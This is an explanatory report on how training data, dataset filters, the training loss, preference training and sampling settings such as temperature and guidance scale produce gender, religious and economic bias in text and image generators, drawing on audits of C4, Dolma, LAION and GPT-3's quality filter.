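# How training data produces gender, religious and economic bias in generative AI

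## Generative models, their training data, and what counts as bias

Generative AI models are computer programs that write text or make pictures in response to a written request, or prompt. Developers train them on very large collections of text and images, mostly from the web. Those collections leave some people out and describe others with prejudice, and the models' outputs often show similar patterns.

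The prompt "a photo of a mechanic at work" does not specify a gender, but the picture has to show somebody, and most viewers will see that person as a man or a woman. Similarly, the prompt "a family at dinner" does not specify religion or class, but the picture will show a room with or without a crucifix on the wall, and a large or cramped kitchen. Researchers call such prompts underspecified. The model fills in the missing details with whatever its training has made likely, and it is hard to find out which part of the training was responsible.

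### How the models work

A language model writes one token, a word or a piece of a word, at a time. Common words are usually one token, and rare ones break into several. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) explains that the model's direct output is a set of probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary, that add up to 1. After "The mechanic wiped the grease from", a model might give 0.7 to "his" and 0.2 to "her" (the numbers are invented). The software then draws a token according to those probabilities, or takes the most likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

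Training sets these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers. A training program feeds the model passages from the dataset and checks how much probability it gave to the actual next token. The usual penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the passage continued with "her", the model above would incur a loss of about 1.6; if it continued with "his", about 0.36. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. But the procedure doesn't distinguish a fact about mechanics from a prejudice about them, since either can make the next token easier to predict.

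Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download, work by removing noise. Their design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). One network compresses each training picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder learns to rebuild the picture from it. The developers add random noise to the latent and train a second network to remove it, guided by the picture's caption. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise. In Stable Diffusion, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes, the second network removes this noise step by step, guided by the prompt, and the decoder turns the result into an image. A different random start gives a different image, so researchers can run "a photo of a mechanic" a thousand times and count how often different groups of people appear.

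Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that links text and images, to convert the prompt into numbers for its image network. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the web and the text that accompanied them. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and turns every picture and every text into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for the N real pairs more similar and those for the other N² − N combinations of picture and text less similar. The words "a mechanic" end up close to pictures of mechanics, and also to whatever else tended to accompany the word in the training data. OpenAI released CLIP without that data, so even someone who inspected every picture Stable Diffusion learned from would not have seen all the data that shaped its images of mechanics.

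All of this describes pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict or reconstruct a huge general dataset. For language models, the result is a base model, which continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train the base model on example requests with good answers, and then on judgments, from people or other models, that one answer is better than another. A chatbot therefore learns from data at several stages. One that writes "they" for the mechanic may have learned to do so in post-training, even though its base model still strongly favours "he".

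### Where the data comes from

Most large text datasets begin with the archive of Common Crawl, an organisation that has copied public web pages since 2008 and makes the copies available to anyone. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages, with three to five billion more added each month. Developers rarely train on the raw archive because much of it is menus, error messages and duplicates. Dataset builders first pass it through a series of automatic filters.

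Google researchers built C4, an early and widely used dataset of this kind, from Common Crawl. It has about 175 billion tokens. They kept a page only if a language detector gave it a 0.99 probability of being English. They removed pages with fewer than five sentences, lines that did not end in punctuation, and every page containing a word from a public list of obscenities. Albalak and colleagues note a complaint that such lists also remove legal and medical pages.

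Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, is bigger, and Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) documented it at length in *Dolma*. It draws on Common Crawl, computer code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, public-domain books, Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Processing reduced about 200 terabytes of raw text to 11 terabytes, or three trillion tokens. The language filter required an English score of only 0.5, but it still removed 61.7% of the web text by size. Further filters removed repeated paragraphs, text that did not look like prose, and sentences that a classifier scored as hateful or sexual.

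These seemingly routine decisions also determine whose writing a model sees. A strict English detector tends to discard text in the dialects of minority groups, such as African-American Vernacular English, which Albalak and colleagues give as a reason for lower thresholds. (C4 and Dolma used different detectors, so their thresholds of 0.99 and 0.5 are not directly comparable.) Serrano and colleagues cite evidence that "quality" filters favour text resembling the writing of wealthier or more educated people. Soldaini and colleagues, who used such filters, call the criteria behind them "inherently ideological".

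The best-known open image collection is LAION-5B, from the non-profit group LAION. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, searched Common Crawl for images with alt text, the short description that a web page supplies for screen readers and search engines. They discarded tiny files and very short texts, then used CLIP to score how closely each remaining image matched its text. They removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26. The filtering removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. The team tagged offensive material instead of removing it, and warned against using the data in deployed systems without carefully checking for possible biases. After links to suspected child sexual abuse material were discovered in the dataset, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned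 version with about 5.5 billion pairs. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) recounts this history.

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on the English part of LAION-5B and on subsets chosen for high resolution and for visual appeal. A small model built on CLIP rated the visual appeal. CLIP therefore influenced which image-text pairs entered the dataset, which of them counted as attractive, and how the finished model processes a prompt.

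Researchers can download C4, Dolma and Re-LAION-5B and count what is in them, but they cannot do this for the training data of the models most people use. Companies commonly treat that data as a trade secret, and Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, trace the growing secrecy to competition and fear of liability. Besides web pages, companies may use licensed archives, users' conversations, commissioned writing and the output of other models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose and found training data among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index replaced many of its questions that year, which may account for some of the drop.

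The European Union's AI Act now obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. At the start of December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 such summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The summaries it had graded for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models received between C+ and D+. In August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) complained that most developers who named Common Crawl did not state which version they had used, and that no developer listed the websites it had crawled. Even a very good summary would be little help in studying bias, because a researcher needs the text itself to learn, for example, how often "mechanic" appears near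 "he". Most of what researchers know about how training data produces bias therefore comes from open models, which are usually smaller or older than the commercial ones.

### What counts as bias

People often call a dataset "biased" without separating two faults. A dataset can be unreliable, meaning that it misrepresents the world because groups are missing, the selection is skewed, or labels are wrong or incomplete. It can also be prejudiced, meaning that it stereotypes or demeans a group, even if its coverage is complete.

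A dataset can be unreliable without being prejudiced, and vice versa. A collection of wedding photographs might be respectful and correctly captioned but taken entirely in churches, so a model trained on it would have no examples of Hindu or Muslim weddings. A collection of articles about household finances might cover every income group in proportion to its share of the population and have correct labels, but repeatedly describe people on welfare as lazy. Adding photographs of other kinds of weddings would fix the first collection, while adding more articles by the same writers would leave the second as prejudiced as before.

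Researchers may measure a group's representation or its associations. Representation is how often the group appears in a dataset or in a model's outputs. Associations are the roles, traits or topics that appear with the group. For example, a news archive could mention Muslims as often as Christians but mention Muslims mostly in stories about terrorism, a bias that counting mentions would miss.

Any claim of bias also needs a reference distribution with which to compare the model's output. Suppose that a model draws a thousand pictures of "a scientist" and 30% of them show women. Researchers call this perceived gender, because a human or automatic labeller decides who looks like a woman. The 30% share is 20 percentage points below an equal split. If women hold 35% of scientific jobs in the country in question, it is only 5 points below their share of that workforce. If women appear in 25%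 of the training pictures with "scientist" in the caption, the model shows women 5 points more often than its data does, and training has reduced the skew. If the figure in the data were 40% instead, the same output would show bias amplification, which means that a model's output is more skewed than the comparable part of its training data.

Measurement cannot settle which standard is right, because each serves a different purpose. Equal shares represent an ideal. Workforce figures test accuracy, but a model that matches a lopsided workforce will still give lopsided results to anyone who asks for a scientist. Comparing a model's output with its training data shows the effect of training itself, but this is possible only where the data is open. Workforce figures also vary by country and by who counts as a scientist. For religion, there may be no official figure. The United States census, for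 example, does not collect data on it.

Researchers have four main ways to study the link between data and output, and each has limits. A dataset audit counts what is in the data, for example how often job titles and pronouns appear in the same document. It can show that a skew exists but not that any model learned it. An output test prompts a finished model many times and tallies the results. It works on closed commercial systems, but it cannot separate the effects of pretraining data from those of post-training or of hidden instructions that a company adds to the prompt. A dataset-to-model comparison checks whether the output follows the data, for example by comparing the two counts for each job. A close match is good evidence, but not proof, because something else may have produced it, such as a CLIP encoder with its own training data. Only a data intervention, in which researchers change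 the data, retrain the model and measure the effect, tests the cause directly. Soldaini and colleagues used this design to choose Dolma's filters, holding the model's architecture and training procedure fixed so that any difference in results came from the data. But retraining is expensive. Their test models had 1.2 billion parameters and stopped after 150 billion tokens, a twentieth of the full dataset, and a result at that size may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

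## How training turns patterns in data into biased outputs

Training rewards a model for matching its data, so the model also learns any skew in that data. Researchers can calculate from the loss function how close the match should be. After training, the settings people choose when they run the model can make its outputs more skewed than the data was.

### Why a well-fitted model copies frequencies

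Training lowers the average of the negative-logarithm loss over the whole dataset, a quantity that researchers call the cross-entropy. Suppose that many training passages about mechanics reach a point where the next word is either "he" or "she", and that it is "he" in a share p of them. A model that gives "he" a probability of q has an average loss there of

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero when q = p. If 70% of the passages continue with "he", the model's average loss is lowest, at 0.611, when it gives "he" a probability of 0.7. An even split would raise the loss to 0.693, and a probability of 0.9 would raise it to 0.765. The loss therefore penalises a model both for being more even than its data and for exaggerating the imbalance.

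The same holds for a full vocabulary. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, splits the cross-entropy into two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of the data + divergence of the model from the data

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the data's frequencies after every context. Thrampoulidis gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which might be followed by "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". Training moves the model's probabilities for those words towards their frequencies in the text, whether or not those frequencies reflect stereotypes.

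Real models only approximate this. Their last step gives every token at least a tiny probability, so they can't give a probability of zero to words that never occur in a given place. Most long passages also occur only once, so a model has to pool similar passages. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data, but they argue that pretraining leaves a model roughly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities agree with the frequencies on average. According to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), errors accumulate as a model generates text, so a long story can drift away from frequencies that the model gets right one word at a time.

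### What an underspecified prompt brings out

The skew is not visible with many prompts, because they already indicate gender. After "Maria is a mechanic, and", nearly all relevant text continues with "she", and so will the model. "The mechanic said that" does not indicate gender, so the model falls back on the pronoun frequencies for all the mechanics in its data. The skew is visible only over many runs, since even a perfectly balanced model has to write one pronoun or the other each time.

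Bias in the output also depends on the prompt's wording, because each prompt brings out the frequencies of the training examples that resemble it. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that Stable Diffusion drew mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work", so the model has no single gender ratio for attorneys.

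### Temperature and guidance

A model that has learned the 70% figure exactly will write "he" 70% of the time only if the software draws tokens with the model's exact probabilities. Most software lets users change these probabilities with a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the software squares them, so 0.7 becomes 0.49 and 0.3 becomes 0.09, which gives "he" a share of 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. At 0.25, the share is about 97%, and if the software always picks the most likely word, it is 100%. Temperatures below 1 leave an even split unchanged but magnify an uneven one. Always picking the most likely word also erases the difference between a job that is 52% male in the data and one that is 95% male, because the model will write "he" every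 time for both.

Image generators have a similar control, the guidance scale. In the method that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, the network makes two predictions at each step of noise removal, one with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt. The software then exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = empty-prompt prediction + w × (prompted prediction − empty-prompt prediction)

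With w = 1, this is just the prompted prediction. Users normally choose a higher w, and the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 7.5, because stronger guidance gives cleaner pictures that fit the prompt better. It also makes the pictures less varied. Ho and Salimans compare the effect to sampling at a low temperature.

A simplified case shows what this can do to gender. Suppose that gender is the only thing that varies between pictures, that 70% of the unguided pictures of some job show men, and that an empty prompt gives equal numbers of men and women. Guidance with w = 2 then raises the men's share to 84%, exactly as a temperature of 0.5 does. But if the empty prompt gives 60% women, the men's share rises to 89%, because guidance pushes away from whatever the empty prompt tends to produce. A job with 70% women in its unguided pictures would rise only to 78% women. (These figures are illustrative.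 *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) cites several proofs that real guidance does not sample from the neatly sharpened distribution that such sums assume.)

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, found the same lopsided pattern in practice. They divide a model's total bias into model bias, which is present at a reference guidance scale, and guidance bias, which appears as the scale moves away from that reference. In FLUX.2, an image model from Black Forest Labs, the share of women varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points across five guidance scales. They then compared low and high guidance using four prompts for each of 25 occupations. Stronger guidance increased the majority gender's share in 96.2% of the cases where men hold most of the real jobs, but in only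 39.6% of those where women do.

Kim and colleagues traced much of this asymmetry to an empty prompt that leaned female. When they shifted it towards men, the difference in amplification strength shrank from 8.2 points to 4.7. This is good evidence for the mechanism because they changed the guidance without changing the trained network. Since guidance affects bias, two researchers can report different biases for the same model if they use different guidance scales.

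### Routes that simple counts miss

A model can also link a trait to a group through a third word, even if the trait and the group never appear together. Suppose no sentence in a dataset calls public-housing tenants lazy, but 40% of the passages about them mention welfare, compared with 5% of those about homeowners. Suppose also that elsewhere in the data, "lazy" appears in 10% of passages about welfare and 1% of other passages. A model that combined these patterns would link tenants to "lazy" 4.6% of the time and homeowners 1.5% of the time. Deleting every insulting sentence about tenants would not remove the link. Language models are prone to forming such indirect links because they represent words as lists of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists.

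In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found that direct counts left 30 to 40% of the variation in gender bias unexplained in the image models they studied. They name indirect association as one likely reason but did not measure it, so how much of the unexplained variation it accounts for is unknown. Researchers testing finished models have measured a similar effect from ordinary details in a prompt, such as an object that the data mostly pairs with one gender.

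Models also have less evidence about groups that rarely appear in the training data. If a model estimated a 70% share from 10,000 independent passages, chance alone would typically cause an error of about half a percentage point. With 20 passages, the typical error would be about 10 points. Kalai and colleagues prove a related result for isolated facts. If 20% of the birthdays in a dataset appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the dataset contains no mistakes. Their theorem concerns facts with no pattern, so it doesn't directly apply to how a model portrays a small religious community, but both cases involve a shortage of evidence.

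When a model has little data about a group, its errors can be stereotyped rather than random, because it tends to fill the gap from larger groups that resemble it or from the few examples it has. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a stage of training in which an image model depends more and more on particular training pictures while its error on new pictures is still falling. The paper does not use "bias" to mean social bias, but if a dataset has only a handful of photographs of a community's weddings, a model at that stage might make every such wedding look like those few, and the usual measurement of error on new pictures would not reveal the problem.

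Preference training can narrow the outputs further. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to any continuation that occurs in the data, but preference training mainly rewards answers that score well. In its standard form, it also penalises the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets the strength of that penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose 70% of a model's stories about mechanics feature men. If raters score stories about male and female mechanics equally, the share stays at 70%. If stories about men score higher by β, it rises to 86%. This can happen even if raters don't care about gender, because they may prefer conventional stories, which may happen to be about men. Raters with the opposite preference could push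 the share below half.

The theory is stronger than the direct evidence that this happens to social groups. Kalai and colleagues cite measurements showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scores. They also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Training a model hard against mistakes may therefore make its outputs less varied. This could produce a winner-take-all pattern like the one that output tests have found for caste and religion.

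### What theory and controlled studies say about amplification

Bias amplification puzzled researchers because a model that fits its data should reproduce a skew without enlarging it. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to measure it, using a model that labelled the activity in a photograph and the person doing it, not a generative model. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but the model named a man in only 16% of its predictions for cooking. Across 212 activities, the skew towards the majority gender grew by an average of 5 percentage points, and it grew more for activities with a strong initial skew.

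The model amplified the bias because it gave only its highest-scoring answer for each picture, which is like always choosing the most likely word. When a picture left the cook's gender in doubt, the model always chose "woman". Zhao and colleagues removed 40.5% of the amplification by keeping the model's overall predictions close to the training ratios, without retraining it and with almost no loss of accuracy.

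In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) studied when a model relies on group membership. The model had to sort images from standard collections into two classes. The researchers inverted some of the images to create artificial groups, and controlled how strongly inversion correlated with the correct class. The model did not amplify bias when inversion carried no information about the class, but it did at intermediate levels of correlation.

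The amount of amplification depended mostly on whether the group or the class was easier to recognise. Inversion is easy to spot, so the models relied on it heavily early in training and only later learned the harder features of the objects themselves. When Hall and colleagues swapped the two roles, making the class easier to recognise, the models at first reduced the skew. Very small and very large models amplified the skew more than medium-sized ones. More training data reduced amplification beyond a certain point.

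A generative model could take the same shortcut. When a language model has to predict someone's job from a dense paragraph about their duties, the pronoun may be easier to use than the duties. But Hall and colleagues studied two-way image classification with artificial groups, and they say that language modelling needs separate work.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) shows that simplified linear models can amplify bias even when groups are equally large and the data contains no misleading correlations. The paper derives exact formulas for the difference in error between two groups when one model serves both, divided by the difference when each group has its own model. A ratio above 1 counts as amplification. The ratio tended to grow with longer training in models with more parameters than training examples. In some settings, a larger model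 did not close the gap in error for a minority group. The theory implies that a model trained on balanced data can still serve one group worse, but the ratio measures errors, so it does not predict how often a group will appear in outputs, such as how many women a model will draw.

Sampling settings affect how biased an image generator's pictures are. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva et al., 2025) trained models on deliberately skewed datasets, including one of faces in which most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men, and then varied only the sampling settings. The pictures were less skewed than the data when guidance was weak and there were few steps of noise removal, but more skewed when guidance was strong. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of "lawyer" portraits that fitted the stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps,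 and it kept rising after picture quality had levelled off. The same trained network can therefore reduce or amplify the skew in its data, so a claim that a model amplifies bias is incomplete without the settings used.

### Rival explanations and what they predict

Everything above explains how training data *could* produce biased outputs. Three other accounts compete with it, at least in part.

One explanation is that the model's outputs reflect society accurately. Most mechanics are men, so most text about mechanics is about men, and the model reproduces that pattern. This explanation accepts that a model learns about the workforce only through its data, but disputes that the data distorts anything. This matters for the remedy, because developers can choose to depart from an accurate figure but cannot correct it. The explanation works best for jobs, where official figures exist. It is much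 less useful for judging whether a model's stories portray poor characters as lazy, because there are no comparable figures for laziness.

A second explanation is that the bias comes from post-training. Raters, example answers and hidden instructions all shape a chatbot after pretraining, and they could introduce a bias that the base model lacked or reverse one that it had.

A third explanation for the apparent amplification of bias is that researchers are measuring the wrong thing. Seshadri and colleagues first found that Stable Diffusion amplified the gender skew of occupations by 12.57 percentage points over its training data. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, the figure fell to 0.68 points. Many captions mention gender, especially when it is unexpected (a habit called marking), but the usual test prompts never do, so the first comparison used texts that weren't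 alike. The lower figure somewhat understates the amplification, since a caption that says "female mechanic" tells the model which gender to show. For captions without such words, the figure was 2.05 points, still far below the original estimate.

A hypothetical example shows how evidence could distinguish between these explanations. In this example, men hold 55% of the jobs in an occupation, 70% of the training passages about that occupation are about men, and a chatbot writes "he" 95% of the time.

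Suppose 70% of the training passages about an occupation use "he", but only 55% of its workers are men. If the model is copying its pretraining data, the base model should write "he" about 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, given prompts that resemble those passages. Across many occupations, its outputs should match the text wherever the text and the workforce differ. If the data merely reflects society, a more careful count of the passages should come out near 55%, and so should the base model's outputs. A correlation between outputs and workforce figures can't distinguish these explanations, because the text and the workforce agree for most jobs, so the useful evidence comes from the jobs where they differ.

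If post-training is responsible, the jump towards 95% should appear in the chatbot but not in the base model. Two chatbots built on the same base model but trained on different preferences should also differ in their bias, while changing the pretraining data but keeping the same post-training should make little difference. If the bias comes from measurement, it should change when researchers reword the prompts, replace the tool that labels gender or choose more comparable training passages, even though the model is unchanged. If temperature accounts for part of the skew, that part should disappear when the software samples at a temperature of 1.

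Retraining can also separate direct copying from indirect association. Suppose researchers rewrite the passages so that half concern women, then train a new base model. If direct copying were the only cause, the model would write "he" about half the time. If it still wrote "he" 62% of the time, direct counts near the job title could not explain the excess. Researchers would next check for indirect association through words like "garage" and "overalls", which still appear more often with men in the rest of the data.

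## What audits of training datasets have found

A model can only copy a skew that its data contains, so researchers audit datasets by counting who wrote them, who appears in them and which words appear near mentions of those people. They have counted a good deal about gender directly, but for religion and economic status they have mostly relied on stand-ins such as ethnicity, home values and nationality.

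### Who wrote the text

In *Who Authors the Internet?*, Kuntz and Silva (2023) estimated that women wrote 26.5% of the training data for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Any such estimate involves guesswork, because few web pages state their author's gender. OpenAI had disclosed the model's sources and how heavily it used each one, but not the text itself, so Kuntz and Silva chose a stand-in for women's share of each source and took a weighted average.

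| Source | Share of GPT-3's training data | Women's assumed share | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 60% | 19% | Average of patent owners, Wikipedia editors and journalists |
| Pages linked from popular Reddit posts | 22% | 31% | Reddit users |
| Two book collections | 16% | 50% | Authors of recently published books |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 9% | Wikipedia editors |

The Common Crawl figure affects the overall estimate most and is the least reliable. It gives equal weight to three kinds of website that stood out among the 25 largest in C4, but those 25 websites supply only about 1% of C4's text. If women wrote 40% of the Common Crawl material, the overall estimate of women's share would rise to 39%. The Reddit figure describes the people who shared the links, who may differ from the people who wrote the linked pages. The figure for Wikipedia editors dates from around 2010. Kuntz and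 Silva acknowledge these problems and use them to argue that companies should disclose their data. Their estimate makes a male majority plausible, but the exact number is very uncertain.

Audits can more easily count the people the text is about. Kuntz and Silva report that women were the subjects of 20% of Wikipedia's biographies in 2023, up from 15% eight years earlier, after a campaign by volunteer editors. The gap exists partly because few women in the past could hold the offices that earn a biography, and partly because of editors' choices. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) list the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often. Seven are US presidents, two are prominent figures in Christianity, and the only woman is Queen Victoria.

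Wikipedia made up only 3% of GPT-3's data, but OpenAI also used it as an example of good writing when deciding which other web pages to keep.

### Who appears in the pictures

One of the largest audits of an image dataset covers LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. Girrbach and colleagues downloaded about 376 million of its image-text pairs in 2022 and ran an object detector that draws a box around each person. They discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably match human labels below that size. This left about 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

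Because no team could label that many people by hand, Girrbach and colleagues asked three models that can answer questions about images to label 3 million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. They selected 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all of which had received the same label from all three models, and used them to train a smaller classifier, which then labelled the whole dataset. They followed a similar procedure for ethnicity, with seven categories, but also required each training example to have a caption containing a matching country or ethnic term. For example, a box could serve as an example of "South Asian" only if all three models chose that label and the caption mentioned a term such as "India".

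The classifier labelled 42% of the boxes as men, 35% as women, and the rest as mixed or unclear. Women made up about 45% of the people with a clear perceived gender, a much milder skew than the authorship estimate for GPT-3. Only 17% of images showed both men and women, so captions usually accompany images of one gender or the other. The classifier could not assign an ethnicity to more than half of the boxes. It labelled about 28% as White, roughly four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group. The team found a similar composition in CC12M, another web dataset, which makes it less likely that LAION-400M is an outlier.

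The gender classifier was right 97.2% of the time on test images it had not seen. But those images came from the same selected set, so they left out most of the cases on which the three models had disagreed. The team therefore asked two people to label 648 more images. The classifier and the human labellers never confused men with women. They disagreed mainly about people whom the humans called unclear or mixed, because the classifier sometimes guessed a mostly hidden person's gender from clothing, which could build a stereotype into the counts.

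People agree less about ethnicity. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.638 between the humans and the classifier and 0.654 between the two humans. The classifier therefore agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with each other, but ethnicity is partly a matter of opinion. The gender labels also leave out non-binary people, whom neither the models nor human labellers can reliably identify from a photograph.

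### How quality filters choose text

Most audits examine a finished dataset, but some of the skew comes from what its builders removed. OpenAI's quality filter for GPT-3 was a simple classifier that scored pages by how closely they resembled text OpenAI already considered good. The good examples came from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, and the bad examples were random pages from Common Crawl. Such a classifier learns a weight for each word and short phrase, then adds up the weights it finds in a new page to estimate the probability that the page came from the good collection. OpenAI was more likely to keep pages with high scores. Nobody defined quality, so the filter could favor pages for any feature that distinguished the good examples from the bad ones.

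Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description, using 240 million words from each of the two collections. Their version told the collections apart with about 92% accuracy. To get writing of one type by people from different economic backgrounds, they collected 910,000 newspaper articles that 1,410 American high schools had published between 2010 and 2019. They then matched each school to official figures for its area.

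Schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas received higher scores. The researchers estimated the separate effect of each factor in a regression on 968 schools. An increase of one percentage point in a school's average score went with any one of the following:

- 14 points more of the county's population living in urban areas
- 17 points more of the area's adults holding a university degree
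- a doubling of the area's median home value
- a quadrupling of the number of students

Each effect is small, but they add up. The regression predicts a difference of about 12 percentage points between a school in an entirely urban county, where 70% of local adults have degrees and the median home costs $600,000, and an otherwise similar school in an entirely rural county, where the figures are 20% and $150,000. With the other factors equal, public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, which a simple explanation based on money would not predict.

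Together, these features explained only 14% of the variation in schools' scores. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion articles, subject matter and style explained 34%. An article entirely about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and one about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The main regression on schools did not include topics, so students in wealthier areas may have scored better partly because they wrote more about national politics and less about school food.

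Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the filter favoured better-funded schools because they produce more good writing, by comparing its scores with other standards of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores. Among essays from an English-language exam, the correlation between the examiners' grades and the filter's scores was only 0.12. The question that the candidate had answered affected the score far more, and essays about advertising did especially well. Among books that had won Pulitzer Prizes, poetry and plays scored below non-fiction. The filter was mostly detecting topic and genre, so it disadvantaged rural and poorer writers without selecting much for accuracy or skill.

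The study covers only schools that used one website template, so it leaves out schools with no online newspaper and probably some of the richest schools. The official figures describe the area around a school, not the student who wrote the article. The researchers did not train a language model on the filtered text, so they did not test whether the filter changes how a model writes about poor people.

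In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on a much wider range of writing. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the creators' self-descriptions, and ran the filters on another page from each site. For the filters that produce a score, they checked whose pages fell in the lowest and highest tenths. A version of GPT-3's filter put 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents' pages in the lowest tenth, and 38% of news correspondents' pages in the highest. Five filters that compare a page with a favoured collection gave slightly lower scores to the pages of people in less prestigious jobs, and the relationship was statistically clear.

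The researchers expected the filters to favour the polished text of organisations, but the filters favoured pages by individuals. In one test, hand-written rules from the AI company DeepMind removed 47% of the pages in the most heavily filtered topic, whose typical words were "fashion" and "women", compared with 19% of those about law. This difference may reflect the format of the pages rather than gender bias, because a sample of pages from such heavily filtered topics included many product lists, which contain little ordinary prose.

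### What later filters do

Developers have since changed how they define quality. The builders of FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens, used the language model Llama 3 to rate the educational value of each page in a sample of web pages. They trained a classifier on those ratings and kept the pages it classified as educational. *Data Caricatures* (2025) lists 16 filters, including AskLLM, which prompts a language model directly about whether a page would make good training data, and QuRating, which prompts a language model to apply four criteria.

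These filters select text using another model's judgment instead of the text's resemblance to Wikipedia, so they could pass on preferences that model learned from its own data. The school newspaper result comes from an older kind of filter, so it does not show whether the newer ones also favour wealthier areas. A preference for educational text could have that effect, since it favours textbook prose over conversation.

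Developers have a practical reason to use them anyway. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes training test models on FineWeb-Edu and on DCLM, a more conversational dataset. The first model did better on exam-style questions and the second on common-sense ones. A mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM nearly matched the better dataset on most of these tests. Developers who choose data this way are optimising for test scores and could, without noticing, change whose writing the model is trained on.

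### Stand-ins for income and religion

Researchers can rarely measure a dataset's coverage of poor households or Hindus directly, because web pages rarely include the income or religion of the people who wrote them or appear in them. The available evidence comes from studies of related characteristics, and their findings sometimes conflict.

On wealth, the school study found a small preference for areas with expensive homes, and Lucy and colleagues found one for prestigious jobs. But they found no significant link between a country's filter scores and its economic output. They compared only websites that had already passed a basic test for English, so they could not detect poorer countries' absence from the web itself.

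Counts of where pages come from suggest that this absence is large. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) traced a sample of 175,000 addresses in C4 and found that 51.3% of the pages were on servers in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is a poor guide to who wrote a page, since a blogger in Lagos may use an American hosting company. The captions in LAION-400M are less skewed towards the United States. Girrbach and colleagues found about 602,000 pictures of people whose captions named India and 603,000 whose captions named the United States. India was still heavily under-represented relative to its population, and countries in Africa and South America were also under-represented. None of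 these counts separates rich people from poor people within a country, whether the country itself is rich or poor.

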